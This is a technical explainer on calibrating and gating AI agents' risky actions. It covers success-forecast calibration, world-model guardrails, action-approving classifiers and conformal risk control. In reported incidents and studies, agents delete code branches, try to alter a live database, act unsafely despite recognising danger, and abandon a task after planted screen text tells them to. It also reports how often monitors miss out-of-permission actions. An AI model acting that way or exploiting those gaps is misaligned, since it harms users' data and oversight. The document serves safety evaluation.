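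The stated chance of success became too high late in the run in all four tests. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts of success were about 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. At those same last steps, its confidence in the current action was 31 points too low.

A shield judges single actions, so it matters whether an agent's confidence in each action is reliable. Lin and colleagues could check this in ALFWorld, which includes a planner that computes the distance to the goal after every step. They counted an action as an error if it increased that distance. At the first error of a run, Qwen's average confidence in the action was 86% and Llama's was 84%. The agents later recovered the lost distance in about six out of ten of these runs, but only 8% to 10% of the runs succeeded, mostly because the detour had used up the available steps.

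### Calibration from the whole run

One way to improve the forecasts is to use more of a run's record than a single number. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper on agent confidence, computes 48 figures from the token probabilities of a finished run. They include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, characteristics of the first and last steps, and the run's length. A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum, turns these figures into a probability of success. It needs only a few hundred labelled runs, and in tests with 100 to 400 runs it was more stable than neural networks.

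Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. A language-model judge labelled the outcomes and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the version of the method that drops most of the 48 figures.

| Benchmark | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
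| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Platt scaling cannot provide the gain in ranking seen on SimpleQA and GPQA. Calibration improved most on HLE, but ranking improved least there, so much of the calibration gain probably came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

They also fitted the formula on one benchmark and applied it to another without further training. The last two columns show the results of fitting it on the tested benchmark instead.

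| Fitted on | Tested on | Calibration error | Discrimination | Error if fitted directly | Discrimination if fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Transfer worked between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. It also worked from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, perhaps because both ask for short answers in a fixed form. The last row shows the risk of moving a shield to a new setting. On HLE, the transferred formula ranked as well as one fitted there, but its probabilities were off by 50 points on average.

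Fitting the formula on seven benchmarks together gave a lower calibration error on the eighth, GAIA, than fitting it on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142). GAIA's tasks require planning and tools. The jointly fitted formula had a somewhat worse ranking score, 0.647 against 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

The method improved calibration for all six models that Zhang and colleagues tried on SimpleQA. This shows that it can be fitted to different models, but not that a formula fitted to one model works on another. The larger obstacle for a shield is that it must decide before the run ends, and the last step was often among the strongest signals. The same figures can be computed for an unfinished run, but these results are for finished ones.

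### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent to state, at each step of a run, a better estimate of its chance of success.

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action and the chance, from 0 to 100, that this attempt will succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), and every step in it gets that label.
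3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance as a fraction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is one minus the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, so a model gets the highest reward on average by stating its honest estimate. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% yields an average reward of 0.79, and stating 90% yields 0.43.

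Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld with four variants of this reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the average stated chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so at least one of the four did no better than the constant forecast.

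The first three steps of a run are a fairer test because long failures don't dominate them. On these steps, discrimination rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% with the highest stated confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with an average of 20%.

The agent mostly learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training made no detectable difference, and no variant met the criterion the paper had fixed in advance. This is a serious limitation for a shield, which often has to choose between a good and a bad action within one task. If the storage agent is about to delete the right folder in one attempt and the wrong one in another, an estimate that reflects only task difficulty is the same for both.

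Training on recorded runs from three environments raised the discrimination of the agent's confidence from near chance to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld (text adventure games) and 0.85 in WebShop (simulated online shopping). A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained confidence was better only in WebShop. Some of the agent's signal remained after Hathidara controlled for these two factors.

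The live training also worked in TextWorld, where the agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps. A 14-billion-parameter version of the model improved slightly in ALFWorld. Hathidara retrained the agent in both cases, so the results don't show whether confidence learned in one environment is calibrated in another.

The evidence of transfer is better for single questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. They had each model try every problem five times and rewarded decisions that matched the results. They scored the decisions by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to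 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 obtained by checking agreement among five complete answers. Models trained only on mathematics or science also made better decisions on Python problems, with the best scores rising from 0.36 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for another.

They also found that training can damage the ability that the model is supposed to judge. Models fine-tuned to output only the labels kept, on average, only a third of their mathematical ability, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. But the output is a yes-or-no decision rather than a probability, so a shield could not compare it with a limit.

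### From success to harm

Success and violation are different events. An agent can delete all the old exports, as asked, but also delete a folder the company needed. Or it can give up and fail the task without a violation. The table shows invented results for 1,000 runs of the storage task.

| | No data lost | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | 690 | 10 |
| Task not finished | 298 | 2 |

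The agent succeeds in 70% of runs and causes a violation in 1.2%. If a perfect forecaster predicted which runs would succeed and a shield allowed only those, 700 of every 1,000 runs would go ahead, and 10 of them would lose data. That violation rate, 1.4%, is higher than the rate without a shield, because an agent that succeeds has had more opportunity to delete things.

A forecast of success could limit the risk if "success" included doing no harm. Every violation would then count as a failure, so

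P(violation) ≤ 1 − P(success).

This bound is valid if the forecast is not too high, but it is loose. A shield with a 1% limit would need a forecast of at least 99%, which calibrated forecasts could rarely reach for agents that solve a quarter or a third of their tasks. Overconfident forecasts are also directly dangerous because they make the estimated risk too low. Gemini's forecasts before the coding tasks averaged 99%, which would put the risk at about 1%, but 78% of the tasks failed.

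When success and harm are defined separately, overconfidence about success is only indirect evidence that models underestimate harm. A model that overlooks the bug in a plausible solution may also overlook the one important file in a plausible deletion. But harm is much rarer than failure, so a model that habitually gives moderate numbers would overestimate it. In one check before training, Hathidara's agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. If it gave the same answer about permanent data loss, a shield would block everything.

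A correction learned from success may push estimates of harm in the wrong direction. For GPT's forecasts after the task, a simple correction would divide the odds by about five, which turns the average forecast of 73% into the actual success rate of 35%. If the same model puts the chance that a deletion destroys something at 5%, the correction lowers it to about 1%. If the company had instead asked for the chance that the deletion is harmless, the model would have answered 95%, and the correction would lower that to 79%, a risk of 21%. The correction contains no information about harm, so its effect depends on the wording of the question.

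The company could instead apply Hathidara's method to violations directly, but rare outcomes give the agent little to learn from. The reward is based on the Brier score, so if one run in 200 causes a violation, an agent that always states a risk of zero earns almost the same reward as one that states the correct average of 0.5%. About 97% of the groups of six attempts would contain no violation, and each of these would push the stated risk closer to zero. To get enough violations, the company would have to choose tasks in which they are common and run them somewhere the damage doesn't matter. The agent would then learn the base rate of those tasks, and its estimates would be too high in ordinary use.

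## How well language models forecast harm from an action

A company can use a language model as a world model, asking it what a proposed call will do and whether the result would count as harm, instead of relying on forecasts of success. Researchers have tested some of these predictions, but most of the tests score yes/no warnings, which measures discrimination, not calibration.

### From a predicted outcome to a risk score

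Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

1. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives the user's task, a text description of the screen, the agent's recent steps, its plan and a list of safety rules.
2. The world model writes down what will change on the screen at once and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it does something irreversible.
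3. It lists the rules that this outcome would break and explains why.
4. A fixed function turns the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

In one example, text planted on the screen tells an agent to stop working, and the agent gives up. The world model lists two broken rules, which gives a score of 0.8. This score measures severity. As a probability, it would mean that eight in ten such actions do harm, but here the harm is certain because the agent has abandoned the task. The score depends only on which rules the model lists, so a violation the model considers nearly certain gets the same score as one it considers merely possible.

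Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 answers from larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It learned to reproduce the larger models' risk judgments. If those models give a score of 0.05 to a kind of deletion that destroys something one time in five, SafePred-8B learns to give the same score, and nothing in its training corrects the error.

The guardrail did make agents safer. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%, as judged by a language model. But the percentages correspond to 100 tasks, and one violation in 100 is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%. On recorded runs of web agents, SafePred labelled 90.6% of actions correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. A guard model that doesn't predict consequences,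 gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, labelled 89.4% correctly and flagged only 2.5% of the safe ones.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that predictive guardrails depend on the calibration of their predictions. But the paper's metrics cover rule-following, task completion and yes/no labels, and none of them measures calibration.

### What DreamGuard's scores mean

*DreamGuard* uses a language model only to turn text into numbers. A small neural network keeps a summary of the run so far, predicts the summary after the proposed action, and computes two scores from that prediction. This takes about 25 milliseconds per call.

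The first score estimates whether the action is itself hazardous. It was trained on labels of 1 for hazardous steps and 0 for others, so it could in principle be calibrated, but only for a mix of tasks like the one in SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the labels. SafetyDrift consists of multi-step tasks in which risk builds up towards a violation, and violations are much rarer in ordinary use.

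The second score is meant to warn of a hazard later in the run. Its training targets come from a formula:

target = e^(−(*d* − 1)/1.5)

Here *d* is the number of steps until the hazard. The target is 1 at *d* = 1, 0.51 at *d* = 2, 0.26 at *d* = 3, and 0 for larger *d*. Suppose 10% of runs that contain a certain kind of step reach a hazard later. A perfectly trained network gives that step a score of 10% if those hazards come one step later, 5% if they come two steps later and 3% if they come three steps later, although the chance of harm is 10% in all three cases.

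DreamGuard then combines the first score with two running averages of the second, using a "noisy-or" rule that treats them as independent causes. Without the developers' weights, this rule would combine three scores of 0.2 into 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The two averages largely repeat the same evidence, so the combined score would be too high even if each input were calibrated.

The developers call their thresholds calibrated, but in a different sense. They took the highest score in each of a set of safe runs and placed the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would raise an alarm. This controls false alarms but does not bound the harm the shield lets through. For a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, they set the share of safe runs that raise an alarm to 60%. The guardrail raised the safety rate on 48 unsafe cases from 19% to 73%, while the agent's success on 52 harmless cases fell only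 from 94% to 90%.

They set the thresholds on SafetyDrift and used them unchanged on three other benchmarks. They also tested SafePred on the same recorded runs. The table shows the share of unsafe runs that each guardrail missed and the share of safe runs it flagged.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard, misses | False alarms | SafePred, misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% | 63.0% | 44.4% |
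| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% | 66.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% | 85.3% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's miss rate was at least six times as high on the new benchmarks. Its false-alarm rate also rose, so changing the threshold alone would not restore the original performance. The 3.7% miss rate on SafetyDrift is itself uncertain, because the reported percentages are consistent with one miss in 27 unsafe runs.

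SafePred's miss rates look incompatible with the 99% in its own paper, partly because the tests differed. In Chen and colleagues' test, the agent received advice and could try again, while here SafePred only had to label recorded runs. SafePred's competitors ran this comparison, which may also have affected the results. Still, a company that read only the 99% would expect far better warnings than SafePred gave.

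### Testing the predictions on their own

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, evaluated the quality of the predictions separately from their effect on the agent. They tested seven prediction models on recorded runs from two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench has household tasks in a simulator. At each point in a run, the model predicted whether the proposed action would break a rule, and which one. It did the same for later actions, up to the sixth in the digital workflows (counting the proposed action as the first) and up to the third in the household tasks.

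Models could be accurate overall and still miss many risky actions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 actions break a rule, and a model flags 20 of these and ten harmless actions. Its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of risky actions it flags, is only 40%. Of the 970 actions it passes, 30 break the rule, a rate of 3.1%, so a shield built on these flags could not meet a 1% limit on violations.

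For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action even though accuracy stayed about the same. For Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows, recall was lower for every later action than for the first, regardless of the rules it received or how it made the prediction. However, recall was steadier for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, and in some household tests recall recovered for later actions.

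The rules in the prompt also affected the results. Zhao and colleagues gave the models either the full rules for the task, rules extracted from training examples or, for the household tasks only, general safety advice. Full rules could improve recall without giving the highest accuracy. In the household tasks, recall was weakest mainly with the extracted rules and general advice. A company that uses a world model should therefore put its exact definition of a violation in the prompt, including the 30-day trash period and what counts as a request.

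Some of the decline over later actions may come from requiring a yes/no answer. The model has to predict what the agent will do next, and the recorded run shows only one of the ways it could have continued. Suppose the third action has a 30% chance of breaking a rule. A perfect forecaster that must answer yes or no and maximizes accuracy will always answer "no", so its recall is zero even though its risk estimate is exact. If it could give the 30% estimate instead, a shield with a 5% limit would block the action. Zhao and colleagues scored only the yes/no answers, so their results don't show whether the models had useful probability estimates.

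A shield that judges each call by the harm the call itself causes depends most on the answers about the first action, which were the better ones. But the first action can also cause a harm that appears on day 31, with no sign of it in the next few steps. The benchmark doesn't test whether models foresee such delayed effects, because its labels mark rule violations at particular actions.

### When predictions control the agent

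In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues connected the predictions to live agents. In one version, the agent could consult the world model or ignore it. In the other, a gate checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted risk was too high. The table shows the safety score, then the task-completion score, for the digital workflows, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
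|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score for all four agents. The score deducts penalties for each breach of a boundary, so 78 doesn't mean 22% of runs were unsafe. Differences of two or three points may be noise. Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs with identical set-ups and no prediction. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than that variation.

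In the household tasks, the gate helped only one agent. The share of runs that Gemini finished with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but GLM's fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two changed by less than two points.

The gate also increased token use. On average across the agents, a digital workflow used about 850,000 tokens with the gate and 135,000 without it, 6.3 times as many. Household tasks used 3.2 times as many with the gate.

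Optional advice did little to make the agents safer. On the digital workflows, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their action afterwards 88% to 95% of the time, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model. These results favour a shield that can block actions over one that only gives advice.

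### Corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. The table shows some of the results for Qwen with the gate in place.

| What the agent and the gate received | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predicted risk reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
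| Outcome of a trial run in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was at least as safe with unrelated text in place of the explanation as with the normal prediction. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't have to come from faithful use of the predictions. But four of their five alterations, including this one, left the yes/no risk judgement intact, so the gate could still act on it. Without the explanation, the agent completed fewer tasks, which shows that explanations help agents finish their work. The result doesn't show that the risk judgements are worthless.

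The fifth alteration did reverse the judgement, so the gate blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. The safety score rose because the agent completed almost no tasks. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for task completion. A shield's safety score is therefore meaningless without the completion score.

The trial run is the most informative comparison because it replaces the prediction with the action's actual result in a separate copy of the environment. It made Qwen and GLM agents no safer than the predictions did. For Gemini, it raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but violations remained. A trial run shows only the immediate result of one action, judged by the available safety checks, and an agent can still break a rule later.

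The risk score was too low in one household run, where the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the world model's feedback was to switch off the strip. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the world model now gave a risk of 0.45, with the explanation that the hazard was manageable and the risk was below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

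If 0.45 were a calibrated probability, the shield would have allowed an action with a 45% chance of a violation. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if the score is not a calibrated probability. The model may also have chosen the number to fit the decision, since its explanation referred to the threshold. A company that wants a forecast should keep the threshold out of the prompt and have a separate program compare the score with it.

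### Recognising a danger in the abstract and in a run

A language model may know that a type of action is dangerous and still overlook an action of that type in a long record of tool calls. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 risky runs from a simulator in which a language model imitates the tools, using each run in three ways.

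1. They described the situation in general terms, such as an agent that deletes files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they matter, and asked whether this was risky.
2. They showed the model the actual run, with the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, and asked the same question.
3. They cut the run off just before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent. Another model scored the safety of its next actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

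All the models passed the first test more than 98% of the time. In the second, they recognised 60% to 88% of the dangers, averaging 78%. In the third, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The first two tests can't measure false alarms because every run was risky. A model that always answers "risky" would score perfectly on both, so the near-perfect scores on general descriptions may partly reflect a tendency to give that answer. The 5% to 26% isn't a rate for ordinary use, since Tang and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already done something risky.

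The same model then reviewed each action from outside the agent, after another step had rewritten the run as a general description. The average share of safe continuations rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when the agent's own prompt included safety instructions. This supports keeping the check outside the agent, even if both use the same model.

General descriptions are less suitable for estimating a probability because they can leave out details that determine the risk, such as whether a folder has a backup. The codes in Wang and Sun's chain can also leave out such details.

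A model may contain information about danger even when its decisions don't reflect it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise danger while the model judges actions, then applies them while the model chooses actions itself. For a Qwen model, the probe ranked every dangerous case above every safe one, a discrimination score of 1. But the scores had shifted so far that all the cases fell on one side of the old threshold, so the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe cases, was 50%, the same as guessing.

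The experimenters then reset the threshold using 24 labelled cases, without changing the probe. Balanced accuracy on new cases rose to 97%. It also rose from 50% to 100% for a probe on a Gemma model and from 52% to 92% for one on a Mistral model. These results show that a score with perfect discrimination can still make a useless shield when it is applied in a new setting. However, they are selected results from small, artificial sets of scenarios, and a company would need many more than 24 outcomes to set a threshold where harm is rare.

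### Published error rates of classifiers that approve actions

Commercial agents already use language models to approve actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call by Anthropic's coding agent before the call runs and looks for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several subscription plans now use the classifier by default. It is meant to prevent harm similar to that in the storage example. In an engineering post, Anthropic lists past incidents in which its agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a live database.

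A summary of Anthropic's tests by gu-log (2026) gives these error rates:

| Test set | First stage only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request, misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial cases of data theft, misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage is strict. The second stage clears most of its false alarms but also some harmful actions, so the miss rate more than doubles. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of that kind could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

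If ten of 10,000 calls are harmful, the classifier blocks about eight of them and, because its false-alarm rate is low, only about 40 harmless calls. That is five harmless calls blocked for each harmful one, compared with 50 for the hypothetical shield with a 5% false-alarm rate.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside stress test of 253 actions, in scenarios that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's permission (19.0%), a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%), so its decisions on this test did not distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones.

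Hyrax describes a third test, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers reviewing the same commands blocked only 143, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Sending every doubtful call to a person is therefore a weak fallback if that person sees many of them.

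The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% differ because the test actions differ. A miss rate depends on both the classifier and the harmful actions used to test it, so a company needs one measured on the harms its own agent might cause.

With suitable error rates, a company can work out the violation rate among the calls that a classifier allows. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, it is

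*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

| Test | Misses | False alarms | Rate among allowed calls if *b* = 0.5% | If *b* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data theft | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Real actions beyond the request | 17% | 0.4% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% | 0.5% | 5% |

With the error rates in the second row, a shield would meet a 1% limit at both base rates and would barely meet a 0.1% limit at the lower one. If the true miss rate were 30%, it would no longer meet the 0.1% limit. With the stress-test rates, the classifier has no effect on the violation rate.

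These rates are averages over all allowed calls, so the company still can't tell which of the calls are close to the limit.

### Calibration measured on text

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares the calibration of ten existing guard models, which check what a chatbot's users write and what the chatbot answers, on seven data sets. The models' average expected calibration errors range from 9.5 percentage points for Llama-Guard 3 to 25.8 for a small Granite Guardian model. The paper also introduces a new model with an error of 8.75.

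These errors are large compared with a 1% limit, but they are averages over all estimates and don't show how far off the lowest ones are. The log loss from the same comparison is more worrying for a shield, because this measure heavily penalises forecasts that are confident and wrong. A forecaster that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69, while Llama-Guard 4 has one of 1.69, so some of its most confident estimates must be badly wrong. If these include harmful texts with estimates close to zero, a shield with the same weakness would allow harmful calls that it had rated as almost risk-free.

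*ProbGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to Wang and Sun's monitor of the same name, comes closer to what a shield does because it makes a forecast before the outcome exists. It reads the first few tokens of a chatbot's answer and estimates the risk that the complete answer will be unsafe. The paper checks these estimates against target probabilities with the Brier score and the expected calibration error, but it computes the calibration error with ten equal-width bins, so every estimate below 10% falls in a single group.

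Neither result necessarily holds for tool calls. Whether a text is unsafe depends mostly on the text itself, but the harm from a deletion depends on backups, permissions and what the user meant, and the model's input may include none of these.

None of these works compares the risk that a model states for an agent's action with how often such actions do harm. Zhao and colleagues had a world model that gives risk scores and a copy of the environment in which to run the action, which is most of what such a test needs. They could draw a reliability diagram if they recorded the score for each proposed action before running it and the outcome afterwards. The actions with the lowest scores would matter most for a shield, and at least 299 of these would have to run without a violation to support a 1% limit.

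Without such a test, a company has no basis for comparing a world model's risk estimate directly with a risk limit. It can still use the estimate to rank calls, as CORA does with a scorer trained on labelled phone actions, and set the threshold from recorded outcomes.

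## Setting the blocking threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal methods set a shield's threshold from past actions with known outcomes, which can give the shield a guarantee even when its score is not a probability. Vladimir Vovk and others began developing the first such method, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s, and researchers have since applied the idea to robots. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jordan Lekeufack and others, on making safe decisions from imperfect predictions, as one precedent for CORA, their safeguard for phone agents.

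Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its designers want a circle around the predicted point that contains the pedestrian at least 90% of the time. They take 99 past predictions, measure how far off each one was and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the circle gets a radius of 0.6 metres. When the next error is ranked with the 99 past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This works however bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor leads to a large circle, so the robot has to keep further away.

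A shield needs a limit on harm rather than a prediction region. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never increases when the system becomes more cautious. Harm from executed actions is such a loss, because blocking more actions can't increase it.

### The rule and why it works

1. Collect *n* past proposals with known outcomes, none of them used to train the score. This is the calibration set.
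2. For each possible threshold τ, count the harmful actions with a score of τ or lower. A shield with that threshold would have let these through. Call the number *K*(τ).
3. Choose the largest τ for which (*K*(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α, where α is the risk budget.
4. Execute a new action if its score is at most τ, and block it otherwise. If no threshold passes step 3, block everything.

Conformal risk control guarantees that the next proposed action has a probability of at most α of being both harmful and executed. The guarantee requires the *n* past actions and the new one to be exchangeable, so that the new action was equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1.

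To see why the guarantee holds, suppose someone knew the new action's outcome in advance and added it to the calibration set. They could then pick the largest threshold τ′ at which at most a share α of the *n* + 1 actions are both harmful and let through. The outcome isn't known when the real rule sets the threshold, so the "+ 1" in step 3 counts the new action as harmful and let through. This can only make the rule stricter, so its threshold is never higher than τ′, and a lower threshold never lets more harm through.

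It is therefore enough to check τ′, which depends only on the *n* + 1 actions as a group, not on which came last. The new action is equally likely to be any of these actions, and at most a share α of them are harmful and pass. So the chance that the new action is harmful and passes is at most α.

The argument uses the score only to rank actions, so the score could be a risk from 0 to 1, a severity rating or a count of suspicious words.

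The loss can also be an amount of money, so that losing a $10,000 folder counts 50 times as much as a $200 repair. If no single harm can cost more than *B*, the rule adds up the costs of the harmful actions that would pass, adds *B* instead of 1, and compares the result with a budget for the average cost per proposal. A company with 2,000 past actions and a maximum loss of $10,000 can't set this budget below about $5 per proposal.

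### The storage example

Suppose the company has labelled 2,000 of its storage agent's past actions, and 10 of them were harmful. The number of harmful actions that may pass is 2,001α − 1, rounded down.

| Risk budget α | α × 2,001 | Harmful actions that may pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.01 | 19 | Everything passes |
| 0.2% | 4.002 | 3 | Threshold just below the fourth-lowest harmful score |
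| 0.05% | 1.0005 | 0 | Threshold just below the lowest harmful score |
| 0.04% | 0.80 | None, not even 0 | Everything is blocked |

With a budget of 1%, the shield blocks nothing, because only 0.5% of proposals are harmful. With a budget of 0.2%, suppose the four lowest-scoring harmful actions have scores of 0.03, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22. The threshold is then just below 0.22, and the shield would have blocked seven of the ten harmful actions.

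Tied scores make the shield stricter, which matters because language models tend to give round numbers. If the fourth harmful action and 300 harmless ones all score exactly 0.20, the shield has to block all of them.

Without ties, the rule's harm rate is almost equal to the budget. The next action is both harmful and allowed through only if, once added to the calibration set, it is among the four lowest-scoring harmful actions. The chance of that is 4/2,001, or just under 0.2%, and slightly lower if some calibration sets contain fewer than four harmful actions. For independent data, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that the harm rate falls short of the budget by at most 2/(*n* + 1), or 1/(*n* + 1) for yes/no losses like this one. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any valid rule under exchangeability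 alone, but this example leaves almost no room for improvement.

The smallest budget the rule can meet is 1/(*n* + 1). For the 0.02% limit that suited the $10,000 folder, the company would need 4,999 labelled actions. An ordinary test of the same limit took about 15,000 harmless calls because it gave 95% confidence in the particular shield tested, which is a stronger guarantee than the conformal one.

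### An average over calibration sets

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the bound averages over the new case and the calibration data. A company has only one calibration set, and the harmful actions in it may happen to have high scores. The threshold will then be too high for as long as the company uses it.

In the storage example, this variation is large. If many companies each labelled 2,000 such actions and set a threshold with a 0.2% budget, their shields would let harm through at an average rate of 0.2%. But about 43% of the shields would exceed 0.2%, and one in 20 would exceed 0.39%.

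Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern on a task where errors are more common. A program marks growths in medical images and is allowed to miss, on average, at most 10% of each growth. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

A company that wants confidence in its own shield can replace step 3 with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound used earlier for testing. With 2,000 actions and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.15% if no harmful action passes and 0.24% if one does. A 0.2% budget therefore requires a threshold below the lowest harmful score. The shield then blocks all ten harmful actions instead of seven, and it also blocks more of the harmless ones.

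Trying many thresholds normally weakens a statistical guarantee, but Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that no correction is needed here. The method fails only if it picks a threshold where the true harm rate is above the budget. If it does, the upper bound was also too low at the point where the true rate first crosses the budget, because harm can only grow as the threshold rises. That point is fixed in advance, so the chance of error stays within 5% however many thresholds the company tries.

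*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a gate that decides whether to send a chatbot's answer to the user. To make the threshold vary less from one calibration to the next, it calibrates on batches of answers and gives the answers in each batch random weights. Averaged losses change more smoothly than individual ones, and the thresholds did vary less. But the "+ 1" is now added to the number of batches. If the storage company split its 2,000 actions into 200 batches of ten, its smallest possible budget would be 1/201, about 0.5%, more than twice the 0.2% it wants.

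The guarantee also covers only harm that the labels record, so a judge that misses violations can push the true rate above the budget.

### Harm among the actions that run

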